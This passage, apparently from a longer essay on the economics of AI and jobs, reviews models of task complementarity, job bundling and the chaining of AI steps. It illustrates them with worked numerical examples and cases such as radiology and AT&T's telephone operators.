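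The last tasks can also be the most expensive to automate. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) models how an AI system's cost rises with its accuracy. Good accuracy is relatively cheap, but near-perfect accuracy can cost orders of magnitude more, so firms often do best by automating part of a task and leaving the rest to a person. The paper applies the model to 420 tasks that involve computer vision, such as visual inspection. It finds that firms acting alone would benefit from automating about 11% of this work, measured by what employers pay for it, with most of the saving coming from partial automation. The share rises sharply if one provider can spread development costs across many firms.

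Steeply rising costs are probably the best economic argument against premise 2, but the argument depends on employers saving money when AI displaces working time, which again depends on pooling. Suppose a worker costs £30,000 a year, a system that does 90% of the work costs £2,000, and a system good enough to replace the worker costs £20,000. An employer who can buy the remaining 10% of the labour separately pays £5,000 in total with the cheaper system and has no reason to want the better one. An employer who has to keep the worker full-time pays £32,000 with the cheaper system and £20,000 with the better one. Steeply rising costs therefore weaken premise 2 most for large employers who can pool the remaining work, for whom the premise was already weak.

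### When task qualities multiply

Tasks can also affect each other's value. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed a theory of production named after the O-ring, the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. If $q_i$ is the quality of task $i$, on a scale from 0 to 1, then output is proportional to

$$q_1\times q_2\times\cdots\times q_n .$$

Small errors in each task can add up to a large loss of output. Someone who does each of ten tasks at 99% quality produces about 90% of the maximum output, but at 95% quality they produce only about 60%. Improving one task also raises output more when the other tasks are done well. Raising one task's quality by 10 percentage points adds 10 percentage points to output if the other nine are perfect, but less than 4 if each of them is done at 90% quality.

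Autor applies this to automation in a 2015 passage quoted in *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022), arguing that when a machine makes some steps more reliable, cheaper or faster, the steps people still do become more valuable. A mediocre machine is also costly because the quality of each task multiplies that of the others, so its mistakes spoil good work elsewhere, as happened in GPT-6 Astra's experiment for Epoch AI. An employer whose other tasks go almost perfectly has the most to lose from giving the last one to an unreliable system.

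### How automation frees time for the remaining tasks

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, combine Kremer's idea with the fact that a worker's time is limited. In their model, a worker has $h$ hours to divide between $n$ tasks, and the quality of each task is $a$ times the hours spent on it. The firm can instead rent a machine that does a task at a fixed quality $\theta$, for a cost $r$. The worker does best to divide the time equally, because the product of several numbers with a fixed total is largest when they are equal. If machines do $k$ of the tasks and the worker does the rest, output is

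$$Y(k)=\theta^{k}\left(\frac{ah}{n-k}\right)^{n-k}.$$

If machines do all $n$ tasks, output is $\theta^n$. When the worker still has other tasks to do, automating one has two effects. The machine's quality replaces the worker's on that task, and the worker has more time for each of the others. Gans and Goldfarb call the second effect "focus".

In this invented example, a job has three tasks, and the person's quality on each equals the share of time they spend on it. (This is the formula above with $n=3$ and $ah=1$.) Machine quality is $m$, and $V$ is what the firm would earn if every task had a quality of 1. The table leaves out wages and rent.

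| Tasks done by machine | Output | Value if $V=100$ and $m=0.8$ | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1/27$ | 3.7 | – |
| 1 | $m/4$ | 20 | +16.3 |
| 2 | $m^2$ | 64 | +44 |
| 3 | $m^3$ | 51.2 | −12.8 |

Automating the first of the three tasks can raise output even if the machine is less than half as good at it as the person, because the person then has 50% more time for each of the other two. A person who does all three tasks achieves a quality of 1/3 on each, but automating one increases output as long as the machine's quality, $m$, is above 4/27, or about 0.15.

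The return to automating one task depends on which other tasks the firm has already automated. In the table, a machine of the same quality adds 16.3 when it takes over the first task and 44 when it takes over the second. An employer who estimated the value of each task separately and added up the results would get the wrong total.

As a result, firms may automate several tasks at once. Suppose the wage is 3 and each machine costs 20 to rent. Automating one task adds 16.3 and costs 20, so a firm that tried one task at a time would stop there. Automating two tasks adds 60.3 and costs 40. If machine quality improved smoothly from zero, the firm would automate nothing until $m$ reached about 0.66, and would then automate two tasks at once. Demirer and colleagues also find that adoption happens in jumps, but in their model this is because AI does adjacent steps together.

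Learning on the job could produce a similar pattern. *Workflows and Automation*, a working paper from Stanford, considers the possibility that doing one task makes a worker better at related ones. It finds that automating the first few tasks in such a group has little or no effect on output, because workers keep doing some of those tasks by hand to stay good at the ones that aren't automated. Automating the remaining tasks adds more, because the firm can then use the automation fully. This supports premise 2 without assuming that the worker's wage is indivisible.

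Partial automation can also raise workers' pay. In the illustration, automating two of the three tasks raises the value of the firm's output from 3.7 to 64, but the output would be worth zero if nobody did the third. The firm can therefore afford to pay the person who does that task much more, although actual pay depends on how many other people could do it. The worker keeps the job and may earn more, even though two-thirds of it is exposed to automation. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that exposure scores will overstate job losses when tasks depend on each other in this way.

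### The case for keeping one person

Automating the last task saves the wage $w$ but reduces output from $m^2$ to $m^3$. If the machine is free, the firm gains only when

$$w>V m^2(1-m).$$

With $V=100$ and $m=0.8$, the wage threshold is 12.8. At a wage of 10, the firm makes 54 with the person and 51.2 without, so it keeps the person. At a wage of 20, it makes only 44 with the person, so it is better off automating everything. Any rent on the third machine raises the threshold by the same amount.

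A worker with only one task left does it better than when they had three, which makes that task harder to automate. Good machines on the other two tasks add to this by increasing the value of doing the last one well. If the first two machines were perfect and the third still had a quality of 0.8, the threshold would rise to 20. But the firm saves the wage only when it automates the last task. Premise 2 therefore holds in this model only when the wage is large enough to make up for the drop in quality.

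If machines improve at all three tasks together, the threshold rises and then falls. It is 12.5 when $m$ is 0.5, peaks at 14.8 when $m$ is two-thirds, and drops to 8.1 at 0.9 and 1.0 at 0.99. The threshold is also the most the firm would pay to keep the person if a third machine were free. Better AI could therefore strengthen a worker's position for some time before weakening it quickly. A commenter on the article by Imas warns white-collar workers of the same pattern.

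The result depends heavily on the assumption that quality rises in proportion to time. A receptionist who has three times as long for each visitor probably won't greet them three times as well. If quality instead rises with the square root of time, the job in the illustration is worth 19.2 without machines, and automating one, two or three tasks makes it worth 40, 64 or 51.2. The threshold for the last task is still 12.8, but a firm without machines could afford a wage of 15, and it would replace that worker once it could get three free machines with a quality of 0.8. In the original version, a firm without machines could afford to pay at most 3.7. At that wage, it wouldn't automate the last task until $m$ reached about 0.96. Focusing on fewer tasks therefore protects workers best when extra attention keeps improving the result, which may be true of a difficult negotiation but is less likely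 for booking appointments.

Focus also makes pooling less attractive. If an employer gave one person the leftover tasks of three workers, that person would have only a third as much time for each task. The call centre that saves nine wages by pooling may lose little if the leftover calls are simple, but a law firm that pooled its most delicate cases could lose clients.

### What happens to the last tenth of a job

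Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was optimistic about partial automation at a company event for the finance industry in May 2026. "If you automate 90% of the job," he said, everyone does the other 10%, which expands to fill their time and makes them about ten times as productive. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, reports that he mentioned Amdahl's law and the Jevons paradox. The 19th-century economist William Stanley Jevons noticed that Britain burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient, because people found more uses for cheaper power.

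Amodei had been much gloomier before. In May 2025 he said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, and in January 2026 he called it a "general labor substitute for humans", according to Fortune (2026). Lichtenberg suggests that either new evidence had changed his mind or the earlier warnings had become too damaging for Anthropic. The company had a commercial interest that day, since it launched ten AI agents at the event for work such as drafting credit memos and auditing statements, according to Reuters' *Anthropic deepens finance push as CEO Amodei warns of software disruption* (2026). But the two positions are compatible, because the last tenth of a job can expand only while AI can't do it, and a general substitute for labour would eventually do that part too.

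Even before then, a tenfold rise in productivity preserves jobs only if customers buy ten times as much. Imas describes a firm whose ten workers each make one calculator a day. If each worker becomes able to make ten and customers still want only ten calculators a day, the firm dismisses nine people. The elasticity of demand measures how strongly sales respond to price. If labour is the firm's only cost, the price falls in proportion to labour cost per unit, and the elasticity is a constant $\varepsilon$, then a tenfold rise in productivity multiplies employment by $10^{\varepsilon-1}$. Employment stays the same at an elasticity of 1, falls to 32% of its previous level at 0.5, and roughly triples at 1.5.

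In his essay for EIG, Gans responds to Amodei's remark by arguing that the last tenth grows when it contains the tasks that determine how good the service is and when extra attention improves them. A lawyer who no longer reviews routine documents might spend the time understanding what a client wants, and a better and cheaper service might bring in more clients. If demand doesn't grow, there may be less work for lawyers and fewer of them. Gans expects focus to matter most in professional services, medicine and management, and thinks clerical workers may face more direct displacement.

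Pay and employment can also move in opposite directions. Gans draws here on work by Autor and Neil Thompson, who ask whether automation removes the more expert or the less expert parts of an occupation. If software takes over an accounting clerk's routine bookkeeping, the clerk still handles exceptions and clients' problems. Fewer people can do that job, so wages may rise while employment falls. If automation removes the expert tasks instead, more people can do the remaining work, so employment may rise while wages fall.

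At the surgery, the number of patients limits how much the last tenth of the receptionist's work can grow. The surgery has to pay for the whole day anyway, so the receptionist might spend more of it with upset or confused people, which would improve the service without saving any money. The call centre could keep all ten workers and offer longer conversations, or it could keep one. Amodei acknowledged that companies have this choice, and said that doing more with the same resources requires creativity.

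He also said that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies, which could cause serious disruption. Finding new customers and retraining workers takes time, and AI may become able to do the last tenth of a job before demand for it has grown. Gans adds that pay becomes harder to predict once a firm could credibly automate the whole job, because the worker's contribution may become more valuable just as the firm's alternative improves. If a lawyer's salary rose along with the value of the remaining work, the firm would also save more by replacing that lawyer.

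## When tasks can be separated from a job

According to Premise 3, an employer can't cheaply hand the leftover side tasks to someone else. Whether that is true depends on why the employer gave all the tasks to one person, and on whether that reason still applies once a machine does some of them.

### Why employers bundle tasks

Specialists usually do their own task better than a generalist would, but they have to coordinate with each other. In 1992 the economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy argued that the cost of coordinating limits how finely people divide their work. No historian, for example, specialises in just a few years of history. Coy's *May Your Job Be Messy* describes a talk in which the economist Luis Garicano imagined a more extreme case, a historian who specialises in 13 May 1775. Coordinating with the experts on 12 and 14 May would cost more than the extra knowledge was worth.

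Demirer and colleagues build the same trade-off into their model of job design. Each task has a skill cost $c$ and a time cost $t$, and the wage bill for a job is the total skill it demands multiplied by the total time it takes. If two workers do one task each, the firm pays $c_1t_1+c_2t_2$ in wages, plus a hand-off cost $H$. If one worker does both, it pays $(c_1+c_2)(t_1+t_2)$. Combining the tasks is therefore cheaper when

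$$H>c_1t_2+c_2t_1.$$

When one worker does two tasks that need different skills, the firm pays for each skill while the worker is busy using the other. If hand-offs between workers cost nothing, the firm therefore gives every task to a different worker. AI could favour broader jobs by reducing the skill that a task requires, or narrower jobs by making hand-offs cheaper.

Hand-offs are especially burdensome when nobody knows in advance which tasks a customer will need. In Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job*, Garicano gives the example of a call about a bug that turns out to involve a much harder problem with the customer's account. A customer service firm in Hangzhou has used a specialised AI model for two years, but it still needs people to notice what customers don't say outright and to avoid the kind of exchange that ends up on social media. Separating this work from the routine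 questions would require constant switching between AI and staff, and one of the firm's senior managers said "the coordination cost would be too high". The call about the bite at the English surgery had the same problem, because the receptionist could find out what the patient needed only by talking to them.

Doing one task can also make a worker better at another. A radiologist who has spoken to the patient and read the clinical record will interpret a scan better than one who sees only the image. Serôdio points out in *Even superhuman AI may not replace jobs* that workers also build skill over time by doing related tasks, and that the employer loses this benefit if it divides the tasks between people or machines.

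Finally, someone may have to answer for the result. The economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz observed that when several contributors produce something together, it is hard to tell who contributed what. If an AI system drafts an audit and an accountant signs it, banks and regulators will want to know whom to blame for a mistake. Responsibility is clearer when the same person does the work and signs it.

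### Weak and strong bundles

Garicano and colleagues turn these ideas into a model of a job with two tasks. AI can help the worker with one of the tasks, or do it alone while a person does the other. Splitting the tasks this way incurs an unbundling cost. In a weak bundle this cost is low, so AI takes over the task and the person's job becomes narrower. In a strong bundle the employer can't reassign the tasks independently, so AI improves the work but the same person remains responsible for all of it.

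An invented example, much simpler than the paper's model, illustrates the choice. A worker paid £20 an hour spends six hours on task A and four hours on task B to produce one unit of a service. A free assistive tool can halve the worker's time on task A. AI can instead do task A without the worker for £10.

| | Weak bundle | Strong bundle |
|---|---|---|
| Unbundling cost | £10 | £70 |
| Worker does both tasks without AI | £200 | £200 |
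| Worker does both tasks with an assistive tool | £140 | £140 |
| AI does task A and the worker does task B | £100 | £160 |

The employer splits the weak bundle and keeps the strong one together, even though AI is equally good at task A in both and the two jobs would have the same exposure score.

Garicano and colleagues find that AI reduces employment in weak bundles if demand for the product is sufficiently inelastic. In the example, splitting the weak bundle cuts the labour in each unit from ten hours to four. If the price falls in line with the cost, it halves, and employment falls if the elasticity of demand is below about 1.3. In the strong bundle, labour falls from ten hours to seven and the price falls by 30%, so employment falls only if the elasticity is below 1. At an elasticity of 0.5, the weak bundle loses 43% of its working hours and the strong bundle loses 16%.

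Workers also keep more of the revenue under the strong bundle. In the example, wages account for all of the £140 but only £80 of the £100. An individual's pay is less predictable because it depends on which tasks are left.

Travel agents had a weak bundle because searching for flights, comparing hotel prices and issuing tickets were easy to separate from the rest of the job. Garicano reports that the number of travel agents in the United States is now more than 60% below its peak around 2000. The agents who remain charge planning fees and arrange luxury trips. Average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87% of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99% in 2025. Computers took over similar routine tasks from accounting clerks and inventory clerks, but Harford (2025), in *Whose job is safe from AI?*, reports that wages rose for accounting clerks and fell for inventory clerks. This fits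 Autor and Thompson's account if the inventory clerks lost the more expert part of their work.

Garicano's example of a strong bundle in the same industry is the accountant's job. In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated a 94% probability that the work of accountants and auditors could be automated. A decade later the United States had 1.6 million accountants and auditors. Its Bureau of Labor Statistics expects their number to grow by 5% by 2034, and the number of bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks to fall by 6%. Clerks record transactions and reconcile ledgers, while accountants also interpret tax law for particular clients, sign audits and bear the legal risk.

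These examples are persuasive, but they're easy to choose in hindsight. An economist who sees that accountants kept their jobs and travel agents lost theirs can usually find a reason why one bundle was stronger. A better test would measure unbundling costs before the technology arrived. According to *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (Markus' Academy, 2026), a summary of the talk that Coy describes, good research on which bundles will survive is still lacking.

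### Radiology

In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he added that it might take ten.

Ten years later there is a shortage of radiologists. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) reports that some American hospitals and imaging centres have had backlogs of more than a month. According to *Three Ways to Think About AI and Jobs*, the number of radiologists in the United States has risen by 17% since 2016, and their average salary has risen from about $350,000 to $570,000. Faster, Please!'s *AI and the radiologist apocalypse that wasn't* reports that the number at the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, has risen by 55%.

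Hinton was more accurate about the technology. The American College of Radiology now lists more than 500 AI imaging products that the US regulator has cleared. They spot possible tumours, flag urgent scans, measure organs and help draft reports.

A job is a strong bundle only if something is lost by separating its tasks. Radiologists do more than read scans, which is the usual explanation for why AI hasn't replaced them. In an interview with Mounk, Garicano put scan reading at about 30% of a radiologist's time. The rest includes talking to patients, advising surgeons and deciding difficult cases. But if a hospital with ten radiologists could hand the scans to AI without losing anything by separating them from the other work, it could redistribute that work and employ seven.

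In an experiment with professional radiologists, *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* found that contextual information improved their performance, but AI predictions didn't always do so. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own information. A hospital that gives radiologists an assistive AI tool but keeps their tasks together in one job may therefore get less from the tool than it should.

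Radiologists may get better at using such tools with practice. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced AI for detecting pulmonary embolism, a blocked artery in the lung. Across more than 100,000 scans, the radiologists agreed with 84% of the AI's positive findings and 97% of its negative ones. They rejected 30% of the positives at first, but only 12% by the second year. These figures don't show who was right when the radiologists and the AI disagreed. But if radiologists rarely overrule the AI, a hospital may eventually question paying someone to check every scan.

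Hospitals might also divide the work by case and leave the tasks within each case together. The University of Illinois describes a model of breast cancer screening in which AI reads each mammogram first and refers the ambiguous and high-risk ones to a radiologist. This arrangement cost up to 30.1% less than using only radiologists or only AI, even after counting follow-up procedures and possible lawsuits. The savings come from a model, so a real clinic may save less. Still, they suggest that parts of radiology are a weaker bundle than the occupation as a whole.

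West (2025), in *Radiology Automation Does Not Generalize to Other Jobs*, argues that radiology is a poor guide to other jobs because patients aren't legally allowed to replace a human radiologist with AI. Garicano would count legal responsibility as part of what holds a bundle together, so the two views partly agree. But a legislature can change the law without any change in how the tasks fit together, and most office jobs have no such protection. Radiology shows that a machine can become very good at a job's best-known task without replacing the people who do the job, but the law and an ageing population's demand for more scans make it hard to tell how much of this is due to unbundling costs.

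### Why AT&T took so long to replace its telephone operators

The American telephone company AT&T is a longer and better documented case. Its telephone operators connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. In *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2023) trace how machines took over this one task.

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1889 | Almon Strowger, a Kansas City undertaker, invents a mechanical switching system |
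| 1917 | AT&T begins advising its local companies to use mechanical switching in large cities |
| 1919 | AT&T installs its first dial telephones, in Norfolk, Virginia |
| 1930 | 32% of AT&T's telephones are on dial |
| 1940 | 60% are on dial |
| 1978 | AT&T converts its last manual exchange, on Santa Catalina Island in California |

AT&T had strong reasons to adopt mechanical switching quickly. By the 1920s it was the largest employer in the United States, and more than half of its workers were operators. Its engineers expected the machines to cut the number of operators it needed by 70 to 80%. It also made its own equipment, so it didn't have to persuade a supplier to adapt the machines.

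But besides connecting calls, the operators timed them, wrote the tickets that AT&T used for billing, helped callers who didn't know a number and dealt with faults. AT&T had designed its telephones, directories, prices and even its numbering around operators. In a large city, a caller asked for an exchange by name and then gave a four-digit number, but callers couldn't dial a name on a dial that had only digits. AT&T solved this by printing letters beside the digits, so that callers could dial the start of the exchange's name. It also had to replace customers' handsets, teach customers to dial, rewire its exchanges and get regulators to approve new prices.

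Feigenbaum and Gross call a task like this an "integral task" because it interacts with many of the firm's other activities. In their model, a firm has $n$ activities, each of which requires its own task as well as the integral task. Automating either task reduces the activity's cost by $\alpha/2$. The firm also saves $\beta$ on an activity if both tasks are manual or both are automated. Automating a task requires an investment of $\theta$. The last column below uses invented values of $n=5$, $\alpha=0.3$ and $\beta=0.2$.

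| What the firm automates | Investment | Cost per unit of output | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | $(1-\beta)n^2$ | 20 |
| Only the integral task | $\theta$ | $(1-\alpha/2)n^2$ | 21.25 |
| Everything | $(n+1)\theta$ | $(1-\alpha-\beta)n^2$ | 12.5 |

In this example, automating only the integral task raises the firm's costs, even if the machine is free, because the machine doesn't fit with the work around it. Automating all six tasks cuts the cost per unit by 37.5%. In general, partial automation can't pay when $\beta$ is greater than $\alpha/2$, but full automation can still pay if the savings are large enough to cover the investment. This further supports premise 2, since the firm gains nothing until it automates the other tasks.

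AT&T's approach to automation fits the argument for general agents less well. It mechanised one task instead of building a machine that could do everything an operator did. Customers dialled their own calls, and clerks and mechanics took on other parts of the job. In cities of up to 100,000 people, the number of operators fell by nearly half after the change, and the industry's total workforce there fell by about 30%. The operators who stayed were older on average, probably because long-distance, information and emergency calls required more experience.

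Unbundling costs cannot explain the whole delay either. AT&T tested automatic equipment in the early 1900s and found that it saved little money and gave no better service than operators. The machines took roughly another decade of development to match operators on speed and accuracy. After 1919, the size of the local market mattered most. The number of possible connections grows roughly with the square of the number of subscribers, so manual switching became much harder in large cities and the machines saved more there. By 1940, AT&T and other companies had automated at least part of the network in 98% of the 50 largest cities that Feigenbaum and Gross studied, but in only 7% of those outside the largest 500.

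Competition could have made AT&T move faster, though Feigenbaum and Gross suspect it wouldn't have, because splitting the market would have left each firm with fewer calls over which to spread the investment. The same change took from 1912 to 1976 in Britain and from 1912 to 1991 in Australia, but both countries had state-owned telephone services. None of these cases shows how quickly a firm would redesign itself if a competitor had already done so.

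### Redrawing the job

AT&T reorganized its jobs to fit the machine. In Gans's model of how firms reorganize jobs, a job's wage depends on the task that requires the most expertise. A firm that adds simpler tasks to the job therefore pays the expert's wage for them, but if it gives them to someone else, that person has to work out what the first worker already knew.

Suppose a specialist who earns £60 an hour does five hours of expert work and three hours of simple work, which costs £480. An assistant who earns £20 an hour could do the simple work. That would reduce the total to £360, but the assistant would need time to catch up on each case. If catching up takes seven hours, the total is £500 and the employer leaves the job as it is. If an AI system that keeps good notes cuts the catching up to two hours, the total is £400 and the employer moves the simple work to the assistant, which narrows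 the specialist's job and widens the assistant's.

Automating a task can also redraw a job, and the result depends on the machine. Gans finds that a machine with standardised interfaces splits the job it enters, because other people or systems can use its output without knowing the whole case. If operating the machine requires the context that a particular worker has, that worker's job can become wider instead. (This second result applies to jobs in the middle of the range of expertise, and it assumes that the number of different jobs stays the same.)

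Gans's essay for EIG describes two ways a hospital could reorganise radiology after AI starts reading images. It could create a broad clinical role that combines advising other doctors with overseeing the AI, or it could have a senior clinician do the advising and hire a specialist to monitor the model. A study that assumed the radiologist's job would stay the same could miss much of the effect on pay, because skills that hardly mattered in the old job may be central to the new one. Something similar may be happening in freelance work. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) finds that AI-related projects more often combine tasks that clients rarely used to request together.

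Besides keeping the worker with an assistive tool or replacing the whole bundle, an employer can therefore redesign the work so that a narrow machine fits. This weakens premise 3, because the employer can partly reduce the unbundling cost. The gains from a redesign vary, though. Gans finds that gradual improvements in technology can change the content of jobs considerably while saving little money. At the boundary between two jobs, the next task costs the firm about the same whichever worker does it, so moving that task hardly affects total costs. Standardised interfaces lead to more abrupt reorganisations, which could save much more.

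Redesigning jobs may also protect some workers at the expense of others. In Gans's model, a strong bundle can preserve the most expert job while the firm eliminates a less expert job that used to include the automated task. For example, a hospital might keep all its radiologists but stop employing assistants to measure organs on scans.

### What changes when AI can do the whole bundle

As long as AI can do only part of a strong bundle, the employer's best choice may be an assistive tool, which can be narrow. Once AI can do all of it, the same bundle becomes a reason to replace the worker. In the earlier example, if a single system could do both tasks for £60 with no hand-off between them, the employer with the weak bundle would save £40 of the £100 it was paying, and the employer with the strong bundle would save £80 of its £140. The second employer would save more because unbundling costs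 had kept AI from taking over the easier task.

Whether this favours a general agent depends on how well narrow tools work together. If two tools cost £60 in total but also incurred the strong bundle's £70 hand-off cost, the employer would spend £130, only £10 less than paying the worker. If the tools could exchange everything they needed through shared records, the hand-off might cost almost nothing and the general agent would lose its advantage. An employer can't work out which of these to expect from the cost of unbundling tasks between a person and a machine.

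The main model of strong bundles, by Garicano and colleagues, doesn't cover the stage when AI can do every task in a job. In their model, AI can assist with one of two tasks or take it over, but a person always does the other. Their finding that bundling protects workers therefore assumes that AI can't do everything. Serôdio thinks bundles may slow or even prevent automation, but accepts that it still happens once AI can do all the tasks more cheaply.

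In his lecture, Garicano describes an "autonomy threshold", the level of ability at which AI can do the work alone. AI complements people until it reaches that threshold, then replaces them. Messier jobs have higher thresholds, but messiness alone isn't enough to protect a job. Coy reports that Garicano thinks a kiosk could replace a front-desk receptionist, even though every visitor wants something different, because the work isn't intellectually demanding. This may underestimate what medical receptionists do, since their work is partly clinical.

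*The Economics of Superabundant AI* (Garicano, 2025) models what happens on either side of such a threshold. If computing power is abundant and AI can work without people, everyone who knows less than the AI loses their job, while those who know more handle the problems it can't solve. If every problem still requires a person at some point, everyone stays employed and all the income goes to workers, though their wages become more equal. But the model treats work as separate problems that cost nothing to unbundle, so it can't show whether a strong bundle would speed up or delay the replacement of workers.

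Feigenbaum and Gross come closest to modelling both stages, since in their model full automation can be profitable when partial automation isn't. However, the firm invests in each task separately and benefits from using compatible technology across tasks. Narrow tools that worked well together would provide that compatibility as well as a general agent would. The two-stage effect is therefore a reasonable inference from several models, but none of them establishes it directly.

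Some reasons for bundling tasks would hold up better than others if AI could do the work. A system that took a patient's call, read the record and booked the appointment would keep context that a hand-off loses, which would favour giving it the whole job. Responsibility would favour keeping a person involved. Garicano points out that nobody can sue an AI agent, and that firing one wouldn't reassure anyone. An accounting firm might still need a person to sign each audit even if AI could do all the work behind it. One accountant could perhaps sign for the work that ten used to do, but only if checking an audit took much less time than preparing it.

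## Why AI is given runs of adjacent steps

When an employer uses AI for one step of a job, someone usually has to tell it what to do and check the result. If AI does several steps in a row, a person may need to do this only once for the whole run. Demirer and colleagues build their model of automation around this reduction in human work. The reduction can lead a firm to give AI a step that a person would do better, and it gives the firm a reason to remove human checks between steps.

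### Manual, augmented and automated steps

In the model, a firm's work is a fixed sequence of steps, and the firm has nothing to sell until every step has succeeded. A step is manual if a person does it without AI, augmented if AI does it and a person checks the output, and automated if AI does it and passes the output straight to another AI step. An AI chain is a run of automated steps that ends in an augmented one, so a person checks only the final output.

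For example, a data scientist might choose a business question, find the data, analyse it, draft a report and present the findings. If AI does the middle three steps as a chain, the data scientist reads the draft report but never looks separately at the data or the analysis.

Suppose it takes a person $t$ minutes to instruct the AI and check one attempt at the last step, and that AI succeeds at step $i$ with probability $q_i$, independently of the other steps. The person repeats the whole chain until it works. The expected human time for a chain of $n$ steps is

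$$T=\frac{t}{q_1\times q_2\times\cdots\times q_n}.$$

Each additional step makes the chain more likely to fail, much as in O-ring production, but doesn't add another check, so checking is a fixed cost of the chain. Extra attempts by the AI are also free in the model, as they would be under a flat-rate subscription.

### Giving AI a step that a person does better

In this invented example, a job has three steps, A, B and C. Instructing and checking the AI takes 12 minutes per attempt. AI succeeds at A and C 95% of the time and at B 80% of the time. A person takes 20 minutes each for A and C, and 10 minutes for B.

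| Arrangement | Calculation | Human time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| A person does everything | 20 + 10 + 20 | 50 |
| AI does every step and a person checks each one | 12/0.95 + 12/0.8 + 12/0.95 | 40.3 |
| AI does A and C, and a person does B | 12/0.95 + 10 + 12/0.95 | 35.3 |
| AI does all three and a person checks only the end | 12/(0.95 × 0.8 × 0.95) | 16.6 |

Using AI for B alone would take 15 minutes, so a firm that considered each step separately would leave B to the person and spend about 35 minutes in total. The chain takes about 17 minutes. It fails on 28% of attempts, but leaving B to the person would create two separate AI steps, each needing its own check. The chain would still be faster even if AI failed at B 62% of the time.

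In an example from Demirer and colleagues, AI succeeds at the middle of three steps only 30% of the time, and chaining that step with the last would take longer than leaving it to a person. But the first step takes a person 25 units of time, and AI does it reliably. The firm can add the first step to the chain only by including the middle one too. The three-step chain takes 15.6 units, compared with 35.4 if each step goes to AI or a person, whichever does it better.

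But a single hard step can limit this. Kristin Burnham's *How AI is reshaping workflows and redefining jobs* quotes Peyman Shahidi, one of the paper's authors, as saying that a step that is "super hard for the AI" will undermine the entire chain.

The assumption that a long chain takes no longer to check than its last step is strong, but Demirer and colleagues point out that chaining can still save time if each step adds a little checking time. In the three-step example, chaining takes less time than leaving B to the person as long as each extra step adds less than about 6.7 minutes to every check. An increase that small seems plausible for booking an appointment, since the booking is either right or wrong. It is less plausible for an audit, because someone checking the conclusion may have to go back through most of the work.

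### Why the order of steps matters

Two jobs can contain the same steps and still differ in how much AI the employer uses. Demirer and colleagues illustrate this with two steps that are easy for AI and two that are hard. A person takes 8 minutes to do an easy step. AI succeeds at it 70% of the time, and each attempt takes 6 minutes of human attention, so completing the step with AI takes 8.6 minutes on average, slightly longer than doing it by hand. The hard steps take a person 6 minutes each, and AI is much worse at them.

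If easy and hard steps alternate, the firm uses no AI and the work takes 28 minutes. If the two easy steps are next to each other, AI can do both in a chain that takes 12.2 minutes of human time instead of 16, and the total falls to 24.2 minutes. An exposure score would be the same in both cases.

The paper calls the scattering of AI-friendly steps fragmentation and proposes an index for it. In the simplest case, instructing and checking AI takes one unit of time for every step, and no step takes a person less than one unit. If $h_i$ is the time a person needs to do step $i$ by hand, and $q_0$ counts as 0 because no step comes before the first, the index for $m$ steps is

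$$F=\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big[(1-q_i)\min\{h_i,\,1/q_i\}+q_i(1-q_{i-1})\Big].$$

$F$ is the expected cost for a hypothetical manager who knows in advance which steps AI will get right at the first attempt. The manager puts each unbroken run of these steps into one chain, pays for one check per run, and has every other step done separately in the cheaper way. The first term in the brackets covers the separate steps. The second is the chance that a new run starts at step $i$, which happens when AI gets step $i$ right but fails at the step before it. Only the second term depends on the order of the steps, and its sum is smaller when reliable steps are next to each other, which lowers $F$. In this case, the index always lies between a quarter and five quarters of the lowest cost the firm could achieve, so it is a rough guide to the value of AI in a workflow.

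A lecturer, for example, does background reading, drafts slides and invents examples before the class, and AI could do all of this in one chain. A tutor does similar work, but in between talking to the student. Medical receptionists are more like tutors, since they look up records, compare free slots and write notes while the patient is on the phone.

Fragmentation may not protect such jobs permanently. Demirer and colleagues suggest that AI might enter tutoring as a complete tutor, once it is good enough to chain all the steps of a session. A receptionist's job could similarly change little while AI can do only the steps around the conversation, then change a lot once AI can also hold the conversation.

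### Why many steps can move to AI at once

Chaining also means that improvements in AI can make no difference for a while and then suddenly make a large one. Suppose a job has ten steps that each take a person 5 minutes, and instructing and checking the AI takes 12 minutes per attempt. Even a perfect AI would never be worth using for just one step. The table shows the arrangement that takes the least time when AI is equally reliable at every step.

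| AI's success rate per step | Steps AI does | Human time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 0 | 50 |
| 86% | 7 | 49.5 |
| 90% | 10 | 34.4 |
| 95% | 10 | 20.0 |
| 99% | 10 | 13.3 |

An improvement from 50% to 85% moves no steps to AI, but one more percentage point moves seven. The firm saves only half a minute at first, with larger savings coming later as each further improvement makes a long chain succeed more often. Shahidi told Burnham that below such a threshold "the costs of adopting AI dominate the gains". A firm that has found AI useless on individual steps could therefore be close to reorganising most of the job.

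### Evidence from occupations and business processes

Demirer and colleagues test three predictions of the model: that the steps AI does occur next to each other, that AI is more likely to do a step if it also does the neighbouring ones, and that workflows use less AI when the steps suited to it are scattered. The main data cover 872 occupations in O*NET. They combine the 2023 exposure scores with records of which tasks people use Claude for, and count a task as done by AI if Claude users delegate it or work on it with Claude. By these measures, AI could help with 44% of tasks and did 13%.

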